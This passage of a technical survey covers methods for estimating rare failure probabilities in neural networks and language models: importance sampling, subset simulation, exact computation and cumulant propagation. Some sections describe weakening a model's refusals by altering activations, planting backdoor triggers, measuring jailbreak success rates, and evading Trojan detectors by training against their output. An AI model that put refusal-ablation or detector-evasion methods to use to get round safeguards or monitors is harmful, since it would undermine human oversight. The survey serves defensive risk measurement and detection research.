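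They compared both samplers on the same rare tokens with quadratic logit decomposition, the better of their two methods that extrapolate from activations. The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss, with the typical factor of error in brackets. All figures include the correction fitted to labelled tokens.

| Model | Quadratic logit decomposition | Independent-token gradient | Metropolis–Hastings |
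|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.70 (7.1) | 1.37 (4.4) | 1.55 (6.1) |
| 2 layers | 2.09 (9.2) | 1.70 (6.0) | 1.65 (5.9) |
| 4 layers | 2.16 (9.3) | 1.92 (7.5) | 1.48 (5.3) |

Both samplers beat activation extrapolation on average at every model size. The better sampler's loss was lower than activation extrapolation's by 0.33 on the smallest model and by 0.68 on the largest. The independent-token method got worse as the models grew, while the Metropolis–Hastings method held steady. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less like linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens.

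Within these averages, scores varied widely by prompt type. One type lists phrases such as "A for" followed by a word beginning with A, then ends with a letter for the model to complete. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis–Hastings method scored 0.55 on these prompts and the independent-token method scored 2.30. On Spanish text the order reversed, and the Metropolis–Hastings method did worse than activation extrapolation at all three model sizes. Using one sampler for every input distribution will therefore produce labels of very uneven quality.

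The samplers also need more computation than the comparison suggests. Unlike quadratic decomposition, each needs a separate set of runs for every target token. Gradients require additional computation, and the Metropolis–Hastings method used 50% more runs than the nominal 65,536 because it discarded the beginning of each walk. ARC notes that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better than either method. But a typical error of a factor of five after correction is large for a training label. The builder would have to average it out over many networks, which would not remove errors that the networks share.

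### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

When the model's own randomness makes a failure rare, the builder can change the model and leave the prompt alone. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this for the chance of a harmful answer to a given query. Its authors, Angell, Singhal and colleagues, weaken a model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activations, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by

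w = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

A model generates text one token at a time, so this weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences build up over a long answer. If the logarithm of each ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight would have a standard deviation of 2 after 400 tokens and 4 after 1,600. A version altered too strongly produces many harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and their weights are so close to zero that they add almost nothing to the estimate.

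Angell and colleagues keep the two versions close by weakening refusals only partially, mixing the two models' probabilities at each token, and switching back to the original model after a set number of tokens. After the switch every ratio is 1, so the rest of the answer adds no variation to the weights. They choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing proportion and the switching point together by the cross-entropy method, which reweights harmful answers from a trial set of proposals to look for the proposal closest to the perfect one. They tune on 10% of the queries and use the resulting settings for all.

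The tests covered 313 harmful queries and five openly available models. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴, where the same number of ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answer. In further tests on flattery and made-up facts, the advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

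The comparison provides little information about probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. At that level, 10,000 answers contain one positive on average, so the reference values are very noisy. Angell and colleagues also left out queries whose reference value was zero, so any query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ that stayed in the comparison had a reference value at least ten times too high. Some of their reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too low to check against the reference values.

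A missed region here is a kind of harmful answer that the altered model seldom writes. For example, the original model might sometimes begin with a refusal and then comply. An altered model that rarely refuses would rarely produce such answers, so the label would leave most of them out. Mixing in the original model at every token makes these answers possible, but they may still be too rare to appear in the sample.

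The builder could extend the method to a whole instance by drawing a new query from D for each answer, but this would not help find the riskiest queries. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, and the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful rephrasing raised the estimate from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. If a few phrasings account for most of an instance's probability, the builder also needs a proposal over queries.

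### Finding every region in a small network

For some small networks, a program can find every important region and prove that the resulting proposal is efficient. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for piecewise linear models with normally distributed inputs, where the event is the model's output exceeding a threshold γ. These models include networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

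The program looks for *dominating points*, each of which is the most likely failing input in its part of the input space:

1. Find the most likely input that causes the event.
2. Draw a flat boundary through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre of the distribution (after rescaling so that all directions have equal variance), and exclude everything beyond it.
3. Find the most likely failing input among those that remain, and exclude everything beyond it in the same way.
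4. Stop when no failing inputs remain.

The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point. In rescaled units, with r points, any failing input beyond point a has a weight of at most r × e^(−|a|²/2). In the two-tailed example the points are 5 and −4.5, so no failing input has a weight above 2 × e^(−10.125), or 8 × 10⁻⁵. With the one-sided proposal, a failing input could have a weight above 10¹⁵. Bai and colleagues used the bound on the weights to prove that as γ rises and p falls exponentially, the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows only polynomially in γ.

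Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Every ReLU needs one such variable to record whether it is on or off. The solver finds the most likely of all the failing inputs, whereas a gradient search might stop at a local optimum. For a network with ten input features and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the searches found 217 dominating points.

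The search was already too slow for a network of the same size with more inputs. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained one on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They stopped the search after it took a week to find the first 100 points. Each added neuron multiplies the number of possible on-off patterns, and each excluded region adds a constraint to the next search. The method is also harder to apply to language models, because their inputs are discrete tokens, which leaves no normal distribution to shift, and most of their layers are not piecewise linear.

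The builder may not need every point. In the digit experiment, Bai and colleagues got nearly the same estimates using anywhere from 1 to 41 points, and the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. They proved that, under standard conditions, the most likely points are enough as the event becomes very rare, provided the number of draws does not grow exponentially. They still recommend using all the points where possible and warn about underestimates.

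This result is less reassuring for a gradient search. The exact solver finds the most likely point first, so whatever it leaves out is less likely. A gradient search doesn't find points in order of likelihood, and in the two-tailed example the proposal at 5 missed the more likely tail. Minor regions can also add up. If a network has one main region and 10,000 others that are each a thousandth as likely, leaving out the others makes the label too low by a factor of 11.

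### When no positive can be found

Every method so far has to produce at least one positive. Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs SHA-256 codes shows that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to state. In a milder version, a model misbehaves only if the code for its prompt begins with 60 zero bits. If we treat each bit as a fair coin flip, the probability is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

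A proposal is useful only if it makes positives more common, and nobody knows how to choose inputs whose codes are more likely to begin with zeros. Changing one character of a prompt scrambles the whole code, so a near miss doesn't help find a positive. Finding one would take around 10¹⁸ runs whatever the proposal, so the label would be zero, the same as for a model that never misbehaves.

Someone who recognised the hash function in the model's weights could write down 2⁻⁶⁰ without running it. That number is a best guess about bits nobody has computed, and may not be the exact frequency. If D contained only 2⁴⁰ equally likely prompts, the true probability would be a multiple of 2⁻⁴⁰, and almost certainly zero. The best guess would still be 2⁻⁶⁰, because there is about a one-in-a-million chance that some prompt in D triggers the misbehaviour.

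## Building a label from a chain of less rare events

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, approaches the failure through a series of less rare events, so unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need a proposal that already produces positives. It requires a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to causing the failure. For a target token, the score could be its logit gap, which reaches zero when the target has the highest logit.

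### Nine steps of one in ten

Choose rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K, where a score of L_K or more means failure. An input that passes one threshold has passed all the lower ones, so

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

If every factor is 0.1, nine of them give 10⁻⁹. The program estimates them in order:

1. Draw N inputs from D and score them.
2. Set L₁ so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
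3. Copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that makes small changes at the rates D implies and rejects any change that takes the score below L₁. The result is roughly a fresh sample from the part of D above L₁.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new sample. When a tenth or more of a sample fails, take the failing fraction as the last factor and multiply.

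*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for each factor. With much smaller factors, every step is a rare-event problem of its own, and with much larger ones the chain needs too many steps.

With N independent samples, a factor of 0.1 has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × N)), or √(9/N). Squared errors add along the chain, so nine factors give a total error of about √(81/N), which is 28% for N = 1,000 and 10% for N = 8,100. If the survivors stay in the sample and the program runs the system only for the other nine tenths, the whole chain needs 8,100 + 8 × 7,290 = 66,420 runs for a 10% error, while plain sampling would need 10¹¹.

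The error is larger in real chains, because the copies start out identical and are still similar after a short walk. If four samples carry only as much information as one independent sample, the error doubles to 20%. Longer walks help but require more runs. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps between thresholds, a nine-factor chain takes about 80 million runs, still over a thousand times fewer than plain sampling.

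### Why near misses matter

The chain works only for failures that have near misses. The earlier two-token trigger has probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, in a model whose logit gap otherwise reaches zero with probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹². One of the two tokens alone doesn't change the gap, so no threshold favours prompts that are halfway to the trigger. The chain instead approaches zero through ordinary variation in the gap. With N = 8,100, it gets there after about 88,000 runs, with at most about a 1 in 28,000 chance of finding the trigger on the way. The label is then near 1.3 × 10⁻¹², which is about 300 times too low, and the run shows no sign of the error.

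This would change if the score could register a single near miss. Suppose the builder finds a neuron that responds to the first of the two tokens and adds its activation to the score. The trigger then splits into two steps, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. With 500,000 runs per step, the builder can expect about ten successes at each, which is enough for a label with an error of around 45%. Plain sampling would need 12.5 billion runs to reach the same error.

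The score must be gradual, and small changes to an input must also tend to preserve it. The number of leading zeros meets only the first condition for the earlier model triggered by a hash code with 60 leading zeros. Each further zero halves the probability, but any change to the prompt scrambles the code. A walk that starts from a prompt with 20 zeros therefore finds another such prompt about once in a million tries, and the copies stay where they are.

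### Tests on classifiers and activations

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks. Its clearest test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, together with 500 properties. Other researchers had already proved that 172 of the properties had at least one violating input and the other 328 had none. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

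They then estimated how often a small random change to an image alters a classifier's answer. On networks of up to about two million parameters, the estimates matched plain sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. Larger images needed longer walks. Factors much above 0.1 biased the estimates, although in theory larger factors reduce the noise.

Since a failure may be impossible, Webb and colleagues stop the chain and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor. In one experiment the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No sampling could check an estimate anywhere near that small. These zeros can be wrong as labels, because a chain that climbed in the wrong direction can also return zero when a failure is possible.

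The accuracy of subset simulation also depends on the number of inputs and the number of runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it on problems with known answers in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*. On a six-dimensional problem with a probability of 2.15 × 10⁻⁹, its estimate was typically within about 25% of the true value after 206,000 runs. On a 40-dimensional problem with a much higher probability, 3.15 × 10⁻⁵, its estimate was off by a factor of at least 300, though it had only 9,000 runs. Their own method still requires someone to choose the nested events, which it uses to train a proposal distribution in stages before applying importance sampling. It was far more accurate on the 40-dimensional problem with 7,000 runs.

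Parulekar and Liu ran the language-model test that reached the lowest probabilities, down to 10⁻⁹, using Wu and Hilton's instances. Prompts are hard to change in small steps, so their chain moves through the model's final activation vectors, scored by the target's logit gap. They first fit a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary prompts, then treat that distribution as D. Their estimates varied more from token to token than those of quadratic logit decomposition but were less biased, since quadratic decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens. Quadratic decomposition did better under the Itakura–Saito loss because that loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

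Some of the estimates were far too low, most visibly on hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu traced the low estimates to the fitted distribution, whose tail did not match that of the real activations. Longer walks would not help, because the chain would still be measuring the fitted distribution's tail.

### A score learned from known failures

For a failure such as a harmful answer, no one knows how to write down a score that rises gradually. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn such a score from a network's internal representations. They collect labelled failures and normal cases, record the representation of each, and score a new input by how close its representation is to those of the failures, for example by its position along one direction. They then use this score in ordinary subset simulation. The method requires some known failures to start, and a new kind of failure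 may lie in a different direction.

On handwritten digits, SCARCE estimated how often random changes to an image altered the classifier's answer. The average probability was about 4 × 10⁻³, and the average error was between 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A conventional version with a hand-made score gave estimates more than twice the correct probability. But SCARCE used 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image, and the reference values took only a million, so the test shows accuracy on fairly common events with modestly fewer runs.

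The jailbreak test used the representations of a model that judges whether answers are harmful. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, over probabilities from roughly 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so 2.6% can't be read as the true error. The probabilities were low partly because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attack success rate by an assumed share of hostile users, between one in ten and one in a thousand. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which is often enough to measure by counting.

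The smaller the share of hostile users, the more the score's mistakes distort the estimate. If one user in a thousand is hostile, and an ordinary query is a thousandth as likely as a hostile one to cross the score's threshold, the estimate doubles. With a second style of attack and the same share of hostile users, the error was about 42%. The team then refitted a correction factor on labelled examples of the new attacks, which reduced the error to 2.9%. In the rarest case they tried, the target was 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, and a large run after refitting came within 7% of it.

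SCARCE also comes with a high-probability upper bound on its estimate. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability of crossing the score's threshold, at every level of the chain. For δ = 0.05, the estimate could be 20 times too high, so the true probability is probably at least a twentieth of the estimate. That could justify rejecting a model, but not approving one, because it doesn't limit how high the true risk could be. Any unbiased, nonnegative estimate satisfies the same bound at a single level. The proof shows that the bound still holds if the builder looks at every level and stops early, provided the estimated factors are not too high on average.

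### Runaway answers from language models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RARETRAP, which needs only a model's answers. It draws 200 normally distributed numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings of a small second model. The walk changes these numbers, which avoids the difficulty of moving through text. A "severe" answer here is a wasteful one, either at least 20,000 tokens long or almost entirely repetition. Length and repetition can each be used directly as a score.

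Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length. Estimates ranged from 1.0, for a reasoning model that gave an overlong response to every prompt, to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lower limit of 6,000 tokens. In 16 of the 40 open-model cases, the behaviour was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate its probability without a chain. Changing the second model sometimes moved the estimate by two orders of magnitude, because it changes D. The prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in deployment.

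They ran RARETRAP five times in each of four cases and compared the average with plain sampling. All four averages fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range of those comparisons and say they have not validated estimates of much smaller probabilities.

Their version handles ties badly. Many prompts can yield answers of the same length, so more than a tenth of a sample may reach the new threshold while the program still records 0.1. If the threshold has not moved, the true factor is 1 and the label becomes ten times too low. Thresholds repeated in two of their sensitivity runs, and they report no estimate for either. Webb and colleagues' program avoids this error by recording the fraction that reaches each threshold.

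When the randomness comes from the model's own choice of words, the steps of the chain can instead be stages of the answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) pauses a set of partial answers at checkpoints, groups them, resamples within the groups and adjusts their weights. The model then continues each answer as usual, so the method needs no random walk. The paper proves that this procedure preserves the expected probability at every checkpoint, however the program chooses the groups, as long as it uses only information available so far.

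### Training on every level

In the earlier example, a million networks with 65,536 runs each and an average event probability of 10⁻⁹ gave about 66 positives in total. Splitting uses about the same number of runs per network and, under ideal conditions, gives every network a label accurate to within 10%.

Each chain also yields more than one label, because it estimates the probability that the score reaches each threshold on the way to the failure. For Nemotron-Nano-9B with one of the second models, 2,800 runs gave labels of 0.1 for answers of at least 637 tokens, 0.01 for at least 1,267 and 0.0093 for at least 20,000. The last two are nearly equal because most answers that passed 1,267 tokens ran on to the limit. An estimator that takes the threshold as an input could learn the whole curve, including the rare end, where extrapolation gives only a guess.

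The labels from one chain share their errors, however. The label at level k is the product of the first k factors, so a first factor that is 5% too high raises every later label by 5%. For the ideal nine-level chain with N = 8,100:

| Level | Label | Relative error | Correlation with the error at level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 5.8% | 0.58 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 8.2% | 0.82 |
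| 8 | 10⁻⁸ | 9.4% | 0.94 |
| 9 | 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 1 |

The error averaged over the nine levels is about 6%. Running nine separate chains, one for each level, would reduce it to 2.5%. The builder should therefore measure the amount of data by counting networks rather than labels, and should put all the labels from one network in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, an estimator trained on a network's level 8 label and tested on its level 9 label can score well by reproducing the chain's error.

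Another problem with letting the program choose thresholds as it goes is that the noise is then in the threshold, when it should be in the label, which is always exactly 10⁻ᵏ. It is better to choose the thresholds in a trial run, fix them, and count the survivors in a fresh run. The product of the surviving fractions is then unbiased at every level, even if the walks move slowly. Slow walks do make the labels skewed, however, and some chains will die out and give a label of zero. The training form of the Itakura–Saito loss, with its small constant ε, suits such labels.

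When a chain misses a mechanism, its labels go wrong first at the lowest probabilities. In the two-token example, the labels are nearly right down to about 10⁻⁸, but where the label is 10⁻¹⁰, the true probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling with ten million runs can check the first five levels, and all five would pass. Repeating the chain from new starting inputs reveals slow walks, because the results then differ by more than the calculated error, but every repeat would almost certainly miss the trigger too.

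## Using networks whose probabilities can be computed

Splitting and importance sampling can both miss a trigger that no sampled prompt contains. For some small or specially built networks, a program can calculate the probability exactly, so the label covers every way the network can fail. But these networks differ greatly from the ones a developer wants to assess.

### Five sources of exact labels

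The simplest method is to run the network on every possible input and add up the probabilities of the inputs that cause the event. A network that reads n bits has 2ⁿ inputs, so 30 fair random bits require about 1.07 billion runs, and the smallest nonzero label is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each additional bit doubles the number of runs. Biased bits allow much smaller labels for the same number of runs. If each of 20 independent bits is 1 with probability 0.1, the all-ones input has probability 10⁻²⁰, and about a million runs cover every input.

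For a few networks, the probability can be computed with a formula. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the event is that a single neuron's weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The sum is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector, so the probability depends only on how many standard deviations above zero the threshold is. At six standard deviations, it is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formula takes almost no compute, but an estimator trained on single neurons would learn about only one mechanism.

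A third method translates the network and the event into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the inputs that cause the event, then counts the solutions. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, do this for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Their program uses random hash functions to divide the solutions into small groups of roughly equal size, lists all the solutions in one group with a logic solver, and multiplies that group's count by the number of groups. The result is approximate, but the builder chooses the error factor and the confidence level in advance.

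Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. The running time did not depend on the true count, so rare events took no longer than common ones. A day per label is still too slow for a million networks. A time limit can also skew the training set by excluding the networks that are hardest to analyse.

No fast program is likely to compute the probability exactly for every network, because exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Write true as +1 and false as −1. A neuron can then represent the clause "a or b or c" by outputting the sign of a + b + c + 2, which is negative only when all three are false. One more neuron can check that every clause is true. The network outputs +1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, so anyone who knows the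 probability of +1 can work out the number of solutions. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even deciding whether any input produces +1 is NP-complete. Exact computation is also #P-hard for ordinary ReLU networks, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

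Verification programs for ordinary networks therefore tend to compute the probability piece by piece. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the input space into regions that are provably safe or provably unsafe, and *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem according to the values that reach individual neurons. The total probability of the unsafe regions found so far is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the probability of the undecided regions gives an upper bound. For a rare event, the undecided regions must have a tiny total probability. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ and the undecided regions have probability 10⁻⁶, the upper bound is about a thousand times too high.

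The fourth method is to build in a failure that occurs when k chosen input bits match a trigger. With bits written as ±1, a neuron can multiply each chosen bit by its value in the trigger, add the products, and subtract k − 1. The result is 1 when all k bits match and negative otherwise, so after a ReLU the neuron is active only on the trigger. If only this neuron feeds the output that counts as failure, the failure probability is exactly 2⁻ᵏ, or 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a 60-bit trigger. With two triggers, it is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur.

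Planting a trigger by training the network on poisoned examples looks more natural, but the network may then also respond to inputs that almost match the trigger. Suppose it learns a 30-bit trigger and also fails on half of the 30 inputs that have exactly one wrong bit. Each of these inputs is as likely as the trigger, so the true failure probability is 16 × 2⁻³⁰ rather than 2⁻³⁰.

The fifth method multiplies the probabilities of independent conditions. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector that fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. The detector therefore fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸, which ARC estimates using about three million samples, a million for each condition. That is a minimum, because a million samples contain only one positive on average, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three counts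 is zero, which makes the estimated product zero. A label with a 10% error takes about 300 million samples per condition, still about a hundred billion times fewer than plain sampling would need.

Combining this method with enumeration avoids the noise. Suppose three subnetworks each read their own 20 fair bits, and the event requires all three to fire. Running each subnetwork on all of its possible inputs takes about three million runs in total, and multiplying the three resulting probabilities gives an exact label, which can be as low as 2⁻⁶⁰. The subnetworks are independent because their inputs are separate, but independence can't be assumed in a trained network.

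### Where exact understanding stops

ARC's matching sampling principle is meant to cover trained networks too, and *Competing with sampling* states it more precisely. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that receives the weights, an error tolerance ε and an explanation of the network's structure, where the explanation may be about as long as the weights. Given the time sampling takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, the estimator should have a squared error no larger than sampling's.

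The estimator also has to be mechanistic. Suppose it runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 each time. Sampling would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default guess of 0 should instead estimate 100/2ⁿ, unless the network's structure gives a reason to think other inputs also produce 1.

An explanation could satisfy the first version of this principle just by containing the answer. ARC therefore asks for accuracy on average over many random questions about the same network. In another version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as training does. If that version is true and someone finds the algorithms, a developer could train a network and get estimates for it with roughly twice the computation of training alone.

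So far the successes are on random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match sampling at estimating the probability that a random input satisfies a random logical formula, and the probability that all k neurons in a random layer are active. The second probability averages 2⁻ᵏ over random weights, so it shrinks quickly as k grows. Labels that small need a stricter standard than matching sampling's squared error.

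ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows that the difficulty begins with small trained networks. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one that it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not managed to understand it.

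The smallest case that ARC works through has 10 parameters. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to say which is the smaller. It answers by comparing two logits, whose difference should have the same sign as x₀ − x₁. ARC shows that the difference always has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of these regions, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees the right answer. The other two contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line slightly tilted from the diagonal, and it is wrong on inputs between the two lines.

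The error rate follows from the angle. A line of slope 1 + 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian with the diagonal. The wrong inputs form two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin, with a combined angle of 1/2,048. Since the two inputs are independent standard normal numbers, all directions in the plane are equally likely, and the error rate is

(1/2,048)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Plain sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to produce a label with a 10% error.

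The same approach checks every linear region of a network, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate roughly matched sampling. The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and takes ten numbers as input. ARC found that some of the neurons track the largest number so far, but most of the others are densely connected and have no known role. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough. The network's error rate is 4.7%, which sampling can measure to within 10% of its value in about 2,000 runs.

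### Propagating cumulants through random networks

Much larger networks are manageable if their weights are random. The cumulant propagation method of Wu and colleagues estimates the average output of a fully connected network on normally distributed inputs. A simplified version tracks only means and covariances:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. Multiply by the first layer's weights. This step is exact, because the weights determine the new means and covariances.
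3. Treat the value entering each neuron as normally distributed, and calculate the mean and variance of the neuron's output from one-dimensional integrals. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the average slopes of their two activation functions. For a ReLU, the average slope is the probability that it is active. Two neurons that are each active half the time keep a quarter of their covariance.
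5. Repeat for each layer, and report the mean of the output.

To estimate the probability of a rare event, Wu and colleagues replace the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3.

Treating the inputs to that final step as normal would give poor tail estimates, so the full method also tracks higher cumulants. The third cumulant measures skewness, a distribution's lopsidedness. To first order, a skewness of 0.1 raises the chance of exceeding three standard deviations by 44% and triples the chance of exceeding five. Such expansions eventually fail. With a skewness of −0.1, the same correction at five standard deviations gives a negative probability, −3 × 10⁻⁷. Anyone using these estimates as labels has to check for such failures.

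Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth, to reach a given small error their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested ReLUs experimentally. At width 256, the gain was about 1,000 times with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. The method also does badly on narrow networks. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

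The rare-event test used random networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers and a final threshold. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, a number that makes plain sampling useless for probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to be that accurate, about 1,100 times as many as the same computation allows. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. At still lower probabilities, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

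The method saves a great deal of computation when labelling events with probabilities around one in a million, but it can't label events nearly as rare as planted triggers can. Its errors come from the cumulants it drops, so repeating the calculation gives the same error. A builder should compare the estimates with sampling on some of the more common events and check whether the errors average out across networks.

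The method relies on random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that activations in a wide random network are nearly normal, and that the low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from normality. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need something to identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are less reliable once a network is partly trained.

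### Three gaps between synthetic and trained networks

An estimator trained on exact labels has learned from networks chosen because they were easy to analyse. Three differences between those networks and a large trained model could make the estimator fail on the large model.

The most obvious difference is size. Baluta and colleagues' largest network has about 51,000 parameters, and the random networks of width 256 have a few hundred thousand. A language model with seven billion parameters is more than 20,000 times larger than either, so the estimator has to find a single trigger neuron among far more irrelevant weights.

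Synthetic networks may also differ from trained ones in structure, even if they are just as large. A hand-written trigger neuron has k equal weights and a matching bias, and few other neurons in a trained network look like that. An estimator could score perfectly on synthetic networks by learning to recognise this pattern and read off k. A trained model might implement the same trigger across many neurons and several layers, where the pattern would not appear.

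The third gap is in how common each mechanism is. When the evidence is ambiguous, an estimator trained with a proper loss gives the average label of similar-looking training networks, so its estimate depends on how common each mechanism was in training. Suppose half the synthetic networks contain a trigger, and some pattern in the weights is ten times as likely with a trigger as without one. When the pattern is present, the estimator gives a trigger a 91% probability. If only one real network in a thousand has such a trigger, the correct probability is 1%, and the estimate is about 90 times too high. Leaving a mechanism out of the training set has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low.

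### Detectors trained on poisoned networks

The closest evidence on these gaps comes from research on backdoors, also called Trojans. Several teams have trained detectors on large sets of poisoned networks and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Because the detectors output only yes or no, these tests measure how well they recognise a mechanism, not how well they estimate its probability.

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained 2,048 poisoned and 2,048 clean networks for each of several tasks, including recognising images and spoken commands. They drew each trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency at random. Their detector feeds ten inputs to the network under test and passes the outputs to a small classifier, without reading the network's weights. Training adjusts both the inputs and the classifier. The whole preparation for one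 task took about 14 hours on a single graphics card.

The detector averaged an AUROC of over 97% on triggers similar to those in training. It also did well on several kinds of unfamiliar network:

| What was new | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trigger shapes, many covering far more of the image | 89% to 99.9% |
| A different malicious goal, shifting every class to the next | 98.6% to 100% |
| Attacks that do not poison the training data | 93% to 99.99% |
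| Network architecture | 81% to 90% |

The detector did worst on architectures it had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues tested this with six large image-recognition architectures, training the detector on five at a time and testing it on the sixth. They had only 64 training networks per architecture and did not report how the detector did on familiar architectures with so few, so the smaller training set may explain some of the drop. They also tested only 32 networks of each architecture, which leaves each score uncertain by about seven percentage points.

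Xu and colleagues trained their detector on networks that were much worse at their tasks than the networks under test, because the defender had little data. On one set of colour images, the training networks were 39% accurate, compared with about 61% for the networks under test, and the detector still scored 92% to 95%. Realistic performance may therefore matter less in synthetic training sets than one would expect. But the detector needed examples of the failure, since it did no better than chance on several tasks when it learned from clean networks alone.

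An attacker who knew the detector's parameters could always evade it by including its output in the training loss. A version of the detector with secret random parameters was harder to evade, scoring 76% to 97% against such attacks. A developer who trains a model to lower a learned estimate puts the same kind of pressure on the estimator, even unintentionally.

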